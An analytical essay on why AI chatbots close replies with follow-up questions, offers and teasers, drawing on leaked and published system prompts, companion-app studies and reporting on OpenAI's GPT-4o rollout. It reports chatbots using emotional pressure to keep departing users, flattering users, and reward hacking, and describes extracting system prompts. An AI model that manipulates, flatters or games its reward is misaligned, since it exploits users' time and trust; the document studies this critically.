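# Follow-up questions and offers in AI chatbots: deliberate design or side effect of training

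## What the behaviour is and where it can come from

AI chatbots often answer a request and then invite the user to send another message by asking a question, offering to do more work or hinting at something left unsaid. Many users don't want this, and complaints began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By March 2023, a user of OpenAI's developer forum was trying to get rid of the closing line (ytu8, 2023, *Could you make ChatGPT stop asking the user to ask questions?*).

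The technology site TechRadar describes a typical case in *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, published after OpenAI released the models GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. The site's AI editor asked ChatGPT what a heart valve replacement is and got a clear explanation with pictures, which was all he needed. But the reply continued with "If you want, I can also explain" and listed four more topics, the last of them famous people who have had the operation ("there are quite a few"). He had been ready to leave, but he spent half an hour reading about celebrities and became convinced that the ending was meant to keep him in the conversation.

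He may be right, but we can't tell from the exchange. The same words could come from an instruction that somebody at OpenAI wrote, or from training that nobody intended to have this result, and there are a couple of possibilities in between. It also matters what kind of ending the reply has.

### Four forms of follow-up

A follow-up is anything at the end of a reply that invites another message. The easiest form to justify is the clarifying question, which asks for something the chatbot needs before it can do the task. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant includes an example from the older GPT-5.2 Instant. When a user requested an archery calculation, the older model asked, "Is this for a game/story/physics learning, or for real archery?" This is a borderline case because the model added that it could go ahead either way, and a question isn't really a clarification if the chatbot can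 manage without the answer.

An offer proposes further work after the chatbot has dealt with the request. A user petition, *Remove Follow-Up Questions from ChatGPT*, quotes one that begins "Would you like me to also cover alternatives to the Turing Test". A teaser hints at useful information and withholds it until the user asks. The words "There are quite a few" make the heart-valve offer a teaser, since two or three names would have fitted on the same line. A clearer example is "You'll never believe…", one of the phrases that OpenAI said it was cutting back in ChatGPT on 16 March 2026.

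Retention messages are replies that try to keep a user who has said they are leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for them in companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with an artificial character. They held short conversations on six apps, said goodbye 200 times on each and sorted the responses by hand. On five apps, an average of 37.4% of the responses used emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?" or "I exist solely for you". The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the responses from the sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used emotional pressure.

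There is some reason to think these forms have different causes. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying questions as scarce in practice, but they should be common if chatbots had simply learned to favour whatever draws another message, since they draw one almost by definition. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that the scarcity comes from how developers collect ratings. Raters usually see one reply at a time, and a complete answer looks better than a question even when the answer rests on a wrong guess about what the user meant. The researchers therefore trained small models on judgments made one exchange later, after a simulated user had answered the question and received a result. Those models did better on ambiguous factual questions, by 4 to 5% on a standard accuracy score. This modest gain doesn't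 prove that ratings explain the behaviour of commercial chatbots, an explanation the researchers present as speculation. It does suggest that ordinary training may suppress clarifying questions while leaving offers unaffected or encouraging them.

The five apps that used retention messages earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, while Flourish, which didn't use them, is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) and sold no premium add-ons at the time. De Freitas and colleagues read this contrast as a sign of design intent. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because they saw the messages but not what produced them. On three of the apps, they talked to popular characters picked at random, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters. A clingy goodbye on Character.ai might come from the company, the person who wrote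 the character, or the training.

Teasers and retention messages overlap. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable chatbot behaviour, groups cliffhangers with guilt about the user's absence as "engagement hooks". That grouping is sensible for catching bad endings but too broad for tracing their cause. In an experiment with 1,161 people, De Freitas and colleagues had a companion chatbot answer each goodbye in one of six ways. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a plain farewell, 0.93 after the "I exist solely for you" line, and 3.60 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". A developer who rewarded a chatbot for further messages would therefore tend to get more teasing than pleading, whether or not anyone had asked for either.

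### Where developers set a default

A default is what a chatbot does when neither the user nor the company deploying it has asked for anything else. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could please all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Developers build defaults in stages, and a habit of follow-up questions and offers could enter at any of them.

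A model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Help-desk chats and tutoring sessions often close with an offer of more help, so the model could pick up the habit here without anyone intending it. Developers choose the sources of the text and seldom publish a full list. Some developers release the model as it stands after this stage, called a base model, so outsiders can count follow-ups before later training affects them. Zhang and colleagues started from released base versions of the Llama and Gemma model families. Nobody outside OpenAI can make such a count for the models behind ChatGPT.

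The developer then trains the base model to imitate good answers in example dialogues. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes these answers as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". Whoever writes the guidelines for the human writers decides, perhaps without noticing, whether an ideal answer ends with an offer. If an older chatbot writes the examples, the new one may learn to end its answers the same way. Developers usually don't publish the examples or the guidelines.

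Preference training comes after that. The model writes replies, people or a second model rate them, and the developer adjusts the first model to make higher-rated replies more likely. People can't read millions of replies, so developers usually rely on the second model, called the reward model, which is trained to predict which reply a person would prefer. The chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on what the reward model learns to predict. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists signals that a company could take from real use: thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether they come back the next day. A reward model that predicts whether the user will send another message will very likely give higher scores to replies with follow-ups, while one that predicts thumbs up or down may not.

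The same issue arises with automated graders. In the scoring instructions of *EthicMind* (2026), a project on emotionally sensitive dialogue, a reply earns seven or more out of ten only if it is tailored to the user and encourages further dialogue or reflection. The instructions exempt farewells. The researchers used this rubric to evaluate chatbots, but a developer who trained on such scores would be rewarding follow-ups, intentionally or not. Outsiders learn about this stage when a developer publishes a paper or has to explain a failure. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI then disclosed that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

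After training, the company deploying a model can still write a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation to instruct the model and usually unseen by the user. This company may be the model's developer or another business that has built a product on it. Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change a default. When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI's staff edited its system prompt before they began the slower work of restoring the previous model. A system prompt can also ask for follow-ups. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over time, the researchers told the chatbot to propose a next step, and to suggest a new line of conversation if the user seemed to be running out of things to say. They also told it to try not to ask a question in every turn. Outsiders can see that follow-ups are intended if a prompt like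 this is published, but they have to guess from the replies if the company keeps it private.

Suggestion buttons belong to the app around the model, and a product team decides on them. They are easy to confuse with the model's own writing. TechRadar found a switch for "Follow-up suggestions" in ChatGPT's mobile app but not on the website. Several people in a forum thread, *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions*, report that the questions kept coming after they turned the switch off. These reports are anecdotal, but the reason may be that the switch controls only the buttons, not the model's text.

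The last decision is which version to release. Developers often compare several candidates in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users receive different versions. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Suppose one candidate happens to end more of its replies with an offer, and its users come back more often. If managers choose that version, offers become standard, even though nobody wrote an instruction to make them and the managers may never have looked at how the replies end. Outsiders see only the version that was released, unless an employee tells them about the others.

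### What "deliberate" can mean

Because so many stages are involved, asking whether follow-ups are deliberate is too broad a question. In the plainest sense, they are deliberate if somebody instructed the model to produce them. The evidence would be a system prompt, a guideline for the people who write or rate examples, or a grader's rubric. The prompt in *Tailored to you* provides that evidence for one research chatbot. A commercial product's system prompt without such an instruction would be much weaker evidence that follow-ups are not deliberate, because the instruction might be in a guideline that no outsider has read.

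A company can also choose a version on a metric that it knows to favour follow-ups. Showing this requires evidence that the metric decided the choice and that the decision-makers knew it favoured follow-ups. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it anyway. In its own account, OpenAI also says that good test results outweighed the doubts of expert testers, though it describes those doubts as being about tone and style. The evidence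 that the metric decided the release is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that the decision-makers knew it favoured follow-ups is partial. The case is also hard to treat as proof about offers such as "Would you like me to...", because the trouble with HH was mostly flattery.

A company may also notice a habit it never asked for and leave it in place. Establishing this requires knowing when staff learned of the behaviour, when they could have changed it, and what they did in between. After three days OpenAI withdrew HH and went back to the March version, known as GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic, and the company kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Follow-ups could survive in the same way, without anyone wanting them, if removing them meant losing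 something else the company valued. A complaint on a public forum doesn't by itself show that the company's staff knew of a behaviour, only that users did.

Finally, the behaviour may be unforeseen. Han and colleagues trained a model partly on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot leave on messages they like. When they optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its replies with repetitive lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal in a way its designers did not want. The researchers had observed that people often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, which probably explains the goodbyes. Rewarding the model for further messages from users would presumably have encouraged it to prolong conversations instead. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) lists fewer "dead ends" among that model's improvements.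 Even this milder aim could have a similar unintended effect, but that is a guess.

Companies have an obvious motive to say they didn't foresee an unpopular habit, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A published statement of intended behaviour helps a little. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that one purpose of the Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is to let people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It also says that training can inadvertently teach a model to depart from the Spec, and that it treats such cases as serious bugs. Better evidence would be internal messages from before the release that show staff expected something else, or a repeat of the training with one signal removed. If the follow-ups then disappeared, that would identify the signal as the cause, but it wouldn't show whether the people who added it had expected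 them.

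## Written instructions that ask for follow-ups or forbid them

Several instructions that developers have written about follow-ups are now public. Some ask for follow-ups and others forbid them. The leaked prompts for Google's Gemini contain both kinds, apparently a few months apart. The strength of an instruction as evidence depends partly on whether the company published it.

### Published prompts and leaked ones

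Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called it the only major lab to do so and noted that its archive goes back to July 2024. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of each current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. None of these prompts apply to the API, the service other businesses use to build on Claude.

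Willison also points out that the published prompt leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, the programs it can call on during a chat. He asked Claude for a list of them, and the list included ask_user_input_v0, which presumably asks the user questions. If Anthropic has written instructions about when to use that tool, the published prompt doesn't include them.

Outsiders depend on leaks to see the written instructions for Gemini and ChatGPT. A user usually gets these by prompting the chatbot to repeat the text that came before the conversation. The model may garble the text or make some of it up, and a company could plant a decoy. Even an accurate leak may show only one of several versions in use.

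Outsiders can check prompt extraction on Claude, whose official system prompt is public. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* compares two unofficial captures, one of them for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The Fable 5 capture matches long passages of the published prompt word for word. It also has instructions about web search that the published text lacks, which fits Anthropic's statement that chats with search use a different version. So extraction can work well on Claude, but outsiders have no official text for checking the Gemini and GPT-5 leaks.

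### Instructions to add a follow-up

The plainest instruction to make offers comes from one of the Gemini leaks. The blog post *Accidentally Uncovering the Gemini Flash 3 System Prompt* describes how Gemini, while answering an unrelated question, output what looks like its system prompt, starting mid-sentence. The text identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash in its free tier and gives the year as 2026. One of its guiding principles is to end, whenever relevant, with "a single, high-value, and well-focused next step" that Gemini can carry out for the user, and the sample wording is "Would you like me to ..."

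Google has not published this text, but it is somewhat more believable than most leaks because the user wasn't trying to extract anything and nothing prompted the model to invent instructions. If the text is genuine, closing offers in the free version of Gemini in early 2026 were deliberate, since Google instructed the model to make them.

The motive is less certain. The instruction's stated purpose is to make the conversation "interactive and helpful". The product team could mean helping users who don't know what Gemini can do for them, or keeping users in the conversation longer. The instruction calls for one relevant offer, which is much more restrained than the list of four topics that TechRadar received from ChatGPT. Gemini might also have ended its replies this way without the instruction, since the model may have learned the habit in training.

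Anthropic has also told Claude to make offers, for reasons that seem to have little to do with prolonging conversations. In an early published prompt, for a Claude model whose knowledge ended in October 2024, Anthropic told Claude to ask after writing code whether the user would like an explanation, and to give one only if the user requested it. Many programmers want only the code, so the likely aim was a shorter reply. In the prompt for Claude 3.7, Anthropic told the model to answer from its own knowledge and offer a web search when one might help but wasn't obviously needed. Anthropic dropped that instruction with Claude 4 and told the model to search immediately for topics that change over time. Both kinds of offer would have led to extra messages when users accepted them, but those messages look like a side effect of trying to do less at first.

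Some offers are safety measures. In the 16 April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which appears in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Anthropic instructs Claude to end answers to factual questions about suicide and self-harm by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help the user find support. Claude shouldn't list specific resources unless the user asks. This ending resembles a teaser in form, but its purpose is evidently precaution. A count based on wording alone would group it with teasers such as the one about celebrity heart patients.

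The newer Claude prompts leave more room for ordinary follow-ups. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language documentation page, contains the English prompt of 1 September 2026. Under this prompt, Claude can spread an answer over several turns and let the person know "that it has more to add if needed". The surrounding lines are about brevity and making the main point easy to find. A model could follow this instruction with a plain remark that it can also cover side effects, or with a cliffhanger, so what users see will depend on how Anthropic trained the model.

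In a sample exchange about copyright in the same prompt, a user asks for a close copy of a famous picture-book cover. Claude declines, proposes an original cover with a title it would invent, and ends by asking, "What title would you want for that cover?" This isn't strictly a clarifying question, because Claude has just said it would invent the title and doesn't need the answer. Anthropic evidently wrote the example to teach something else, and the closing question may be incidental. Models could learn the habit from similar incidental questions in the example dialogues used in training.

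In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic told Claude more openly to ask questions. The versions of 30 October and 9 November in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page with the prompts in English, describe Claude as intellectually curious and as taking part in conversation by "asking specific and relevant questions", though a later line limits it to one question per reply. When users want help deciding how to vote and haven't mentioned their priorities, the November version also tells Claude to give a short, neutral summary and then ask what matters most to them. This reply ends with a question, but it is close to a clarifying question because the answer would help Claude tailor the rest. The general line about curiosity isn't limited to questions whose answers would help Claude, so it could easily encourage ones that the user has no reason to answer.

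Developers can also give instructions to the people who produce training examples. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for contractors who were helping Meta train chatbots to message users first, under the name Project Omni. The guidelines listed better re-engagement and user retention among the project's goals. Meta confirmed that it was testing such messages, and said that a chatbot would write only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages, and would stop if the user didn't respond. The guidelines are written evidence that a company planned for retention, which the Gemini and Claude prompts don't provide. But they cover messages that arrive days later, not follow-ups at the end of a reply, so they don't show why Meta's chatbots end their replies as they do.

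### Instructions to leave offers out

In summer 2025, OpenAI apparently banned the phrase that Google apparently recommended in early 2026. Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt* reproduces a text dated 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, and credits it to a post on X. The text forbids ending with "opt-in questions or hedging closers" and lists seven phrases that the model must not use, including "would you like me to", "if you want, I can" and "shall I". The model may ask one necessary clarifying question at the start of the reply, and should take the next step if it is obvious.

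The leaked text illustrates its rule with a bad reply that offers to write playful examples and a good reply that gives three. So the rule was mainly aimed at offers made in place of the work. But its list of phrases also rules out offering something extra after a complete answer.

The leaked prompt may not be genuine. Çıtak (2025), in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak*, reported on 12 August that OpenAI had neither published nor confirmed it. Users of the forum Hacker News questioned whether others could reproduce it and suggested that it might be a decoy. These objections are reasonable. Çıtak also argues that a single fixed prompt is inconsistent with OpenAI's launch materials, which describe GPT-5 as a system that routes requests. That argument is weaker, because OpenAI could use the same prompt for every model behind the router, or give each model its own, in which case the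 leak could be one genuine version among several.

The leaked text isn't consistent about offers either. A later part on scheduling reminders recommends the line "I can remind you tomorrow, if you'd like", which is very close to the phrases banned earlier. The same part tells the model to lean towards not suggesting tasks. Perhaps different teams wrote the two parts, or perhaps the ban applied only to the ends of replies. Either way, a model given both parts would have had mixed instructions.

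A later Gemini leak has a more detailed rule. On 21 May, mkaramuk (2026) posted *Gemini System Prompt* to GitHub without explaining how they got it. Its "FOLLOW-UP RULES" block sorts requests into two groups. If a request has a definite answer, is a self-contained task or sets strict rules about the output, Gemini should answer it and remove any follow-up questions or menus of options from the end. If a request is broad or ambiguous, or asks for advice, Gemini should answer and then ask one relevant question to move the conversation forward. When Gemini is unsure which group applies, it should leave the follow-up out.

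Under these rules, a question about what a heart valve replacement is would probably get no follow-up, while a request for help choosing a career would get one. The rules change the default by reserving follow-ups for cases in which the user probably has more to discuss. For advice, they still require a question even if the answer was good enough without one.

The two Gemini leaks support each other to some extent because they share section titles, much of their formatting advice and an identical order never to reveal the instructions. The later text lacks the item about ending with a next step, and its follow-up rules come after everything the two have in common, so it looks roughly like an edited version of the same prompt. However, somebody who had seen the first leak could have copied the shared parts. There is also no model name in the later text, so Google may have been using both prompts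 at once in different products. The leaks are therefore decent evidence that Google wrote both kinds of instruction, but weaker evidence that it changed its mind between January and May 2026.

One of the captured Claude prompts in *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* tells Claude not to end by offering to search for, or "dig into", something the user has already requested. If a full answer needs more searching, Claude should do it in the same reply. It should offer to continue only with something the user hasn't asked for. Anthropic hasn't published this instruction. If it's genuine, the company objected to offers that postpone requested work but accepted offers of additional work, which are the subject of many of the complaints about ChatGPT.

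OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, an undated developer guide to a model family of late 2026, contains sample prompts for behaviours that OpenAI has seen in those models. It covers a related habit in GPT-6.2 Astra, which "may propose a next step and wait for confirmation" when it isn't clear what the user wants. To prevent this, developers can add the guide's instructions for the model to make reasonable assumptions that are easy to undo, state them and carry on. Under these instructions, the model should not describe what it could do or offer to do the work unless it has no way to proceed.

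The sample wording does tell the model to stop and ask before any irreversible or destructive action, when the scope of the task changes significantly, or when the user has to make a decision. OpenAI also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. It presents the habit of waiting for confirmation as something a developer may want to adjust, without calling it a fault. The guide concerns software that carries out tasks, often long ones, so it isn't good evidence about how ChatGPT ends an answer to a factual question. Like the leaked GPT-5 text, it tells the model to take the next step without offering it first. This makes the leak slightly more credible, though a forger could have thought of such ordinary advice.

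### Rules for users who are leaving

Anthropic's published prompts cover retention messages separately from offers. The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 says that when a user indicates they are ready to end the conversation, Claude should respect this and not ask them to stay or "try to elicit another turn". Willison compared the prompt with the February version for Opus 4.6 and listed this rule among the changes. He took the rule as an attempt to make Claude less pushy. Anthropic put it in the part of the prompt about refusing requests and gave no reason.

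The rule applies only after the user has shown that they want to stop. TechRadar's editor was ready to leave when he read about the celebrities, but he hadn't told ChatGPT, so a rule like this wouldn't have prohibited the teaser.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further with its prompt for Fable 5, which keeps the rule about departing users and adds a passage on wellbeing. On the Russian-language page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that Claude doesn't want to encourage "continued engagement with Claude", never asks the person to keep talking or expresses a desire for them to continue, and avoids repeating that it is willing to go on. Anthropic probably had emotional conversations in mind, since the passage comes directly after advice about crisis helplines and includes a line about encouraging people to find other sources of support. Read literally, though, it would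 forbid a large share of ordinary follow-ups.

The September prompt for Fable 5.1 does not include the passage. The comparison below covers the published prompts, including the November update for the older model in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026).

| Prompt | Respect a user's wish to stop | Never encourage continued engagement | At most one question per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
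| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, 9 November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, noticed the deletion and guessed that the passage had made conversations end too abruptly, in the best case, or had led people to use Claude less, in the worst. He has no evidence for either guess and says he would love to see the data behind the decision.

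A third possibility is that Anthropic thought the passage was no longer necessary. Companies often fix a behaviour quickly in the system prompt and then address it in the next round of training. For example, the Opus 4.6 prompt included a ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The ban was gone from the Opus 4.7 prompt, and Willison suggests this was because the new model no longer overused them. By September it was back, in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Breunig supposes that the habit was hard to train out or that somebody reported it too late. A missing rule may therefore only mean that the company believes, perhaps wrongly, that it has solved the problem.

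The September prompt also drops the limit of one question per reply and introduces the line about having more to add. Along with the deletion, these changes leave Claude freer to prolong a conversation than it was in June. They are not enough to conclude that Anthropic wanted longer conversations, because the rule about departing users is still there, Anthropic sets out its broader aims in another document, Claude's constitution, and the deleted passage was never in the other models' prompts in the table. The texts do show that Anthropic once wrote a broad rule against encouraging engagement and removed it within three months, without giving a public reason.

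### What a ban reveals about the cause

A ban is less direct evidence than an instruction to add a follow-up. Companies have little reason to write prompt rules against things a model never does, so a ban suggests that the model already had the habit. The seven variations on one offer in the GPT-5 leak look like a list that somebody compiled from real replies. For GPT-6.2 we don't need to infer the habit, because OpenAI says it has seen it. But some bans are probably precautions. Anthropic may have written its rule about departing users because Claude was pleading with them to stay, or because companion apps had received bad publicity for doing so.

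An instruction that forbids follow-ups doesn't show where the habit came from. The model could have picked it up at any stage of training, or the company may have caused it with an earlier instruction. Gemini's first leaked prompt calls for offers, and the second rules out most of them. If the earlier instruction had been the only cause, deleting it should have been enough. The later prompt also includes an instruction to remove follow-ups from replies, which suggests that Gemini was writing them without being told to. That would point to training. Gemini might have been trained on replies it wrote under the old instruction, in which case the habit would have started deliberately and continued after the company changed its decision. This reading assumes that both leaks are genuine and belong to the same product, and a cautious editor might have added the later instruction just to be sure.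 Testing the model without a system prompt would help to separate these explanations.

A ban also doesn't show that the behaviour stopped. The reply about heart valves that TechRadar received in March 2026 continued with "If you want, I can also explain", and "if you want, I can" is one of the seven phrases banned in the leaked GPT-5 text. The leak may be fake. If it is real, OpenAI may have dropped the ban by then, which would have been a decision, or kept it without managing to override the model's training, which OpenAI would have seen as a malfunction.

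In both cases, though, OpenAI would have known about the habit, because a company can't ban a list of closing phrases without having noticed or at least expected them. If the GPT-5 leak is genuine, OpenAI staff knew about closing offers by 7 August 2025 and considered them undesirable. The offers may have begun as an accident of training, but it would be hard to call their presence in ChatGPT seven months later unforeseen.

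## What developers say they aim for, measure and regret

OpenAI's public statements partly fit the ban on closing offers in the leaked GPT-5 prompt. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before the date on that prompt, that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. If OpenAI meant this, it had good reason to stop ChatGPT from adding more topics to a finished answer.

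In the same post, however, OpenAI says that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people will subscribe if ChatGPT really helps them. It also announced pop-up reminders that ask users during long sessions whether it's a good time for a break. The app shows these reminders, and they don't change how the model ends its replies, so ChatGPT could still offer another topic just before a reminder appears.

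The post also says that when somebody asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons, without giving a verdict. So as of August 2025, follow-up questions about serious personal decisions were deliberate. OpenAI's reason was that the decision belongs to the user, and that reason doesn't apply to an offer added to a factual answer.

### What the published principles rule out

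OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec in September 2025. In the 27 October edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the section tells the model not to pursue goals beyond its instructions, such as revenue or upselling for OpenAI. The list of examples is open-ended, but it doesn't include time spent in the product. In March 2026, OpenAI described the same section as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The company may have extended the section by then, or it may have been describing the old wording generously.

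OpenAI published its newest edition on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concern teenagers, questions that rest on false premises, and how models describe their own abilities. The company mentions no change on engagement, so its March description is probably still the best guide to its position.

How the Spec's rule applies depends partly on what counts as "non-beneficial". OpenAI could count the half hour that TechRadar's editor spent on celebrities as learning or as wasted time. The rule is also about the goals a model pursues. A model that ends with an offer because its example dialogues did so isn't pursuing revenue or any other goal, so it could keep the habit without breaking the rule. But OpenAI would break its own commitment if it knowingly trained the model on a signal that rewarded pointless extra messages.

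The Spec advises models to avoid trivial clarifying questions, and OpenAI notes that even generating text may use up the user's time and money. But several of the sample replies that OpenAI marks as correct end with offers. A library assistant that can't print a whole book offers a summary, a character list or an analysis of the themes, "if you like?" A recipe app that won't discuss sports asks whether it can help find a recipe. These offers are easier to defend than most because the chatbot has just declined the original request. Still, they suggest that the Spec's writers saw a closing offer as good manners. If the people who wrote OpenAI's training examples felt the same way, the model could have learned the habit from them, though that is speculation.

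In October 2025 OpenAI also added a section against language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. This is relevant to retention messages such as "I exist solely for you", but hardly at all to offers to explain something else.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. It says Claude should not try to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the person's genuine interest, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection.

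The comparison with a friend counts fairly clearly against teasers and retention messages, but it leaves room for offers. A friend who was a doctor might explain a valve replacement and then ask whether you wanted to hear about the recovery. They would be unlikely to announce that a surprising number of famous people had had the operation and then wait for you to ask who. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the purpose behind a request. For example, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but not necessarily fix them. A reply that did this would often end with something very like an offer.

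Both documents are more than publicity. OpenAI says it trains its models to align with the Spec, and Anthropic says the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Both companies also warn that training can produce behaviour they didn't intend. The documents are decent evidence of what senior staff were willing to commit to in public, but weaker evidence about any particular habit of the models. They also don't establish what the product teams measure when they decide which version to release. OpenAI has at least named return visits as a measure. Anthropic names none in its passage on engagement, though it says in the same document that Claude is central to its commercial success.

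### Time spent and return visits

A time metric adds up the minutes people spend in a product or the messages they send. A return metric records whether they come back on a later day, week or month, however briefly. A follow-up can raise one without changing the other. TechRadar's editor had already used ChatGPT that day when he read the teaser, so his extra half hour would have raised a time metric but not changed the count of that day's users. It would have affected a return metric only if it made him more or less likely to open ChatGPT again.

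Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 users each. Users of the first version send two messages on average, and 400 return the next day. The second version adds teasers, and its users send three messages on average, but only 390 return because some find the teasers irritating. The company would release the second version if it measured time spent and the first if it measured return visits. OpenAI's preference for return visits therefore discourages the most annoying follow-ups.

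It is incomplete because some follow-ups could also bring people back. An offer to turn a list of symptoms into questions for a doctor may show the user something they didn't know ChatGPT could do. If they accept, they might return after the appointment. The offer would then have raised the return metric by being useful, as OpenAI would hope. A teaser might also raise it for a while by making the chatbot feel entertaining, and the numbers would look the same. Irritation may also take months to drive people away, longer than companies usually run an A/B test.

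Most closing offers wouldn't show up even under OpenAI's preferred standard, which is whether people did what they came for. The editor had his answer before the teaser began, so he would count as a success with or without it. A company would notice a difference only if it counted unnecessary time against the model. OpenAI comes close to this when it says less time can be a good sign, but it doesn't say that it scores models that way.

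Frequent use may also be a poor sign of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But for those users at least, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that people come back because ChatGPT is useful.

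The return metric predates the August post. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the journalists that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, asking why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, according to the same article, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

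By October 2025, daily use was also a target. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" that month, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could have reached this goal by attracting new people, and the memo as reported includes no instruction to lengthen conversations or add offers. But tracking return visits as a sign of usefulness is different from telling staff to raise them, because a target gives staff a reason to favor anything that increases the number, whether or not it helps the user.

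### How the GPT-4o update got through

Two detailed accounts, one from OpenAI and one from its employees, describe how the company came to release the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them. The candidate changes for this update affected how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each looked beneficial alone. The reward signal based on thumbs ratings seemed sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that staff found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

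The combined model then did well on nearly everything OpenAI measured, with generally good results in automated tests of behaviour and in the A/B test. The release process included no test designed to detect flattery, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI acknowledges that some staff who tried the model by hand had doubts, but says that nobody had explicitly flagged flattery. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss flattery. The two accounts may both be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the employees' account suggests the warning was much clearer.

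The evidence that the model was also too eager to keep the conversation going is weaker. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite one team member as the source for the team's unease, and OpenAI doesn't mention this complaint. OpenAI doesn't mention daily returns either, and says it launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well. But the employees' account of the return rates is more credible, because four people gave it and it agrees with what OpenAI later said about its metrics.

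OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update. In its account of 2 May, the company said that launching was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid more attention to its testers.

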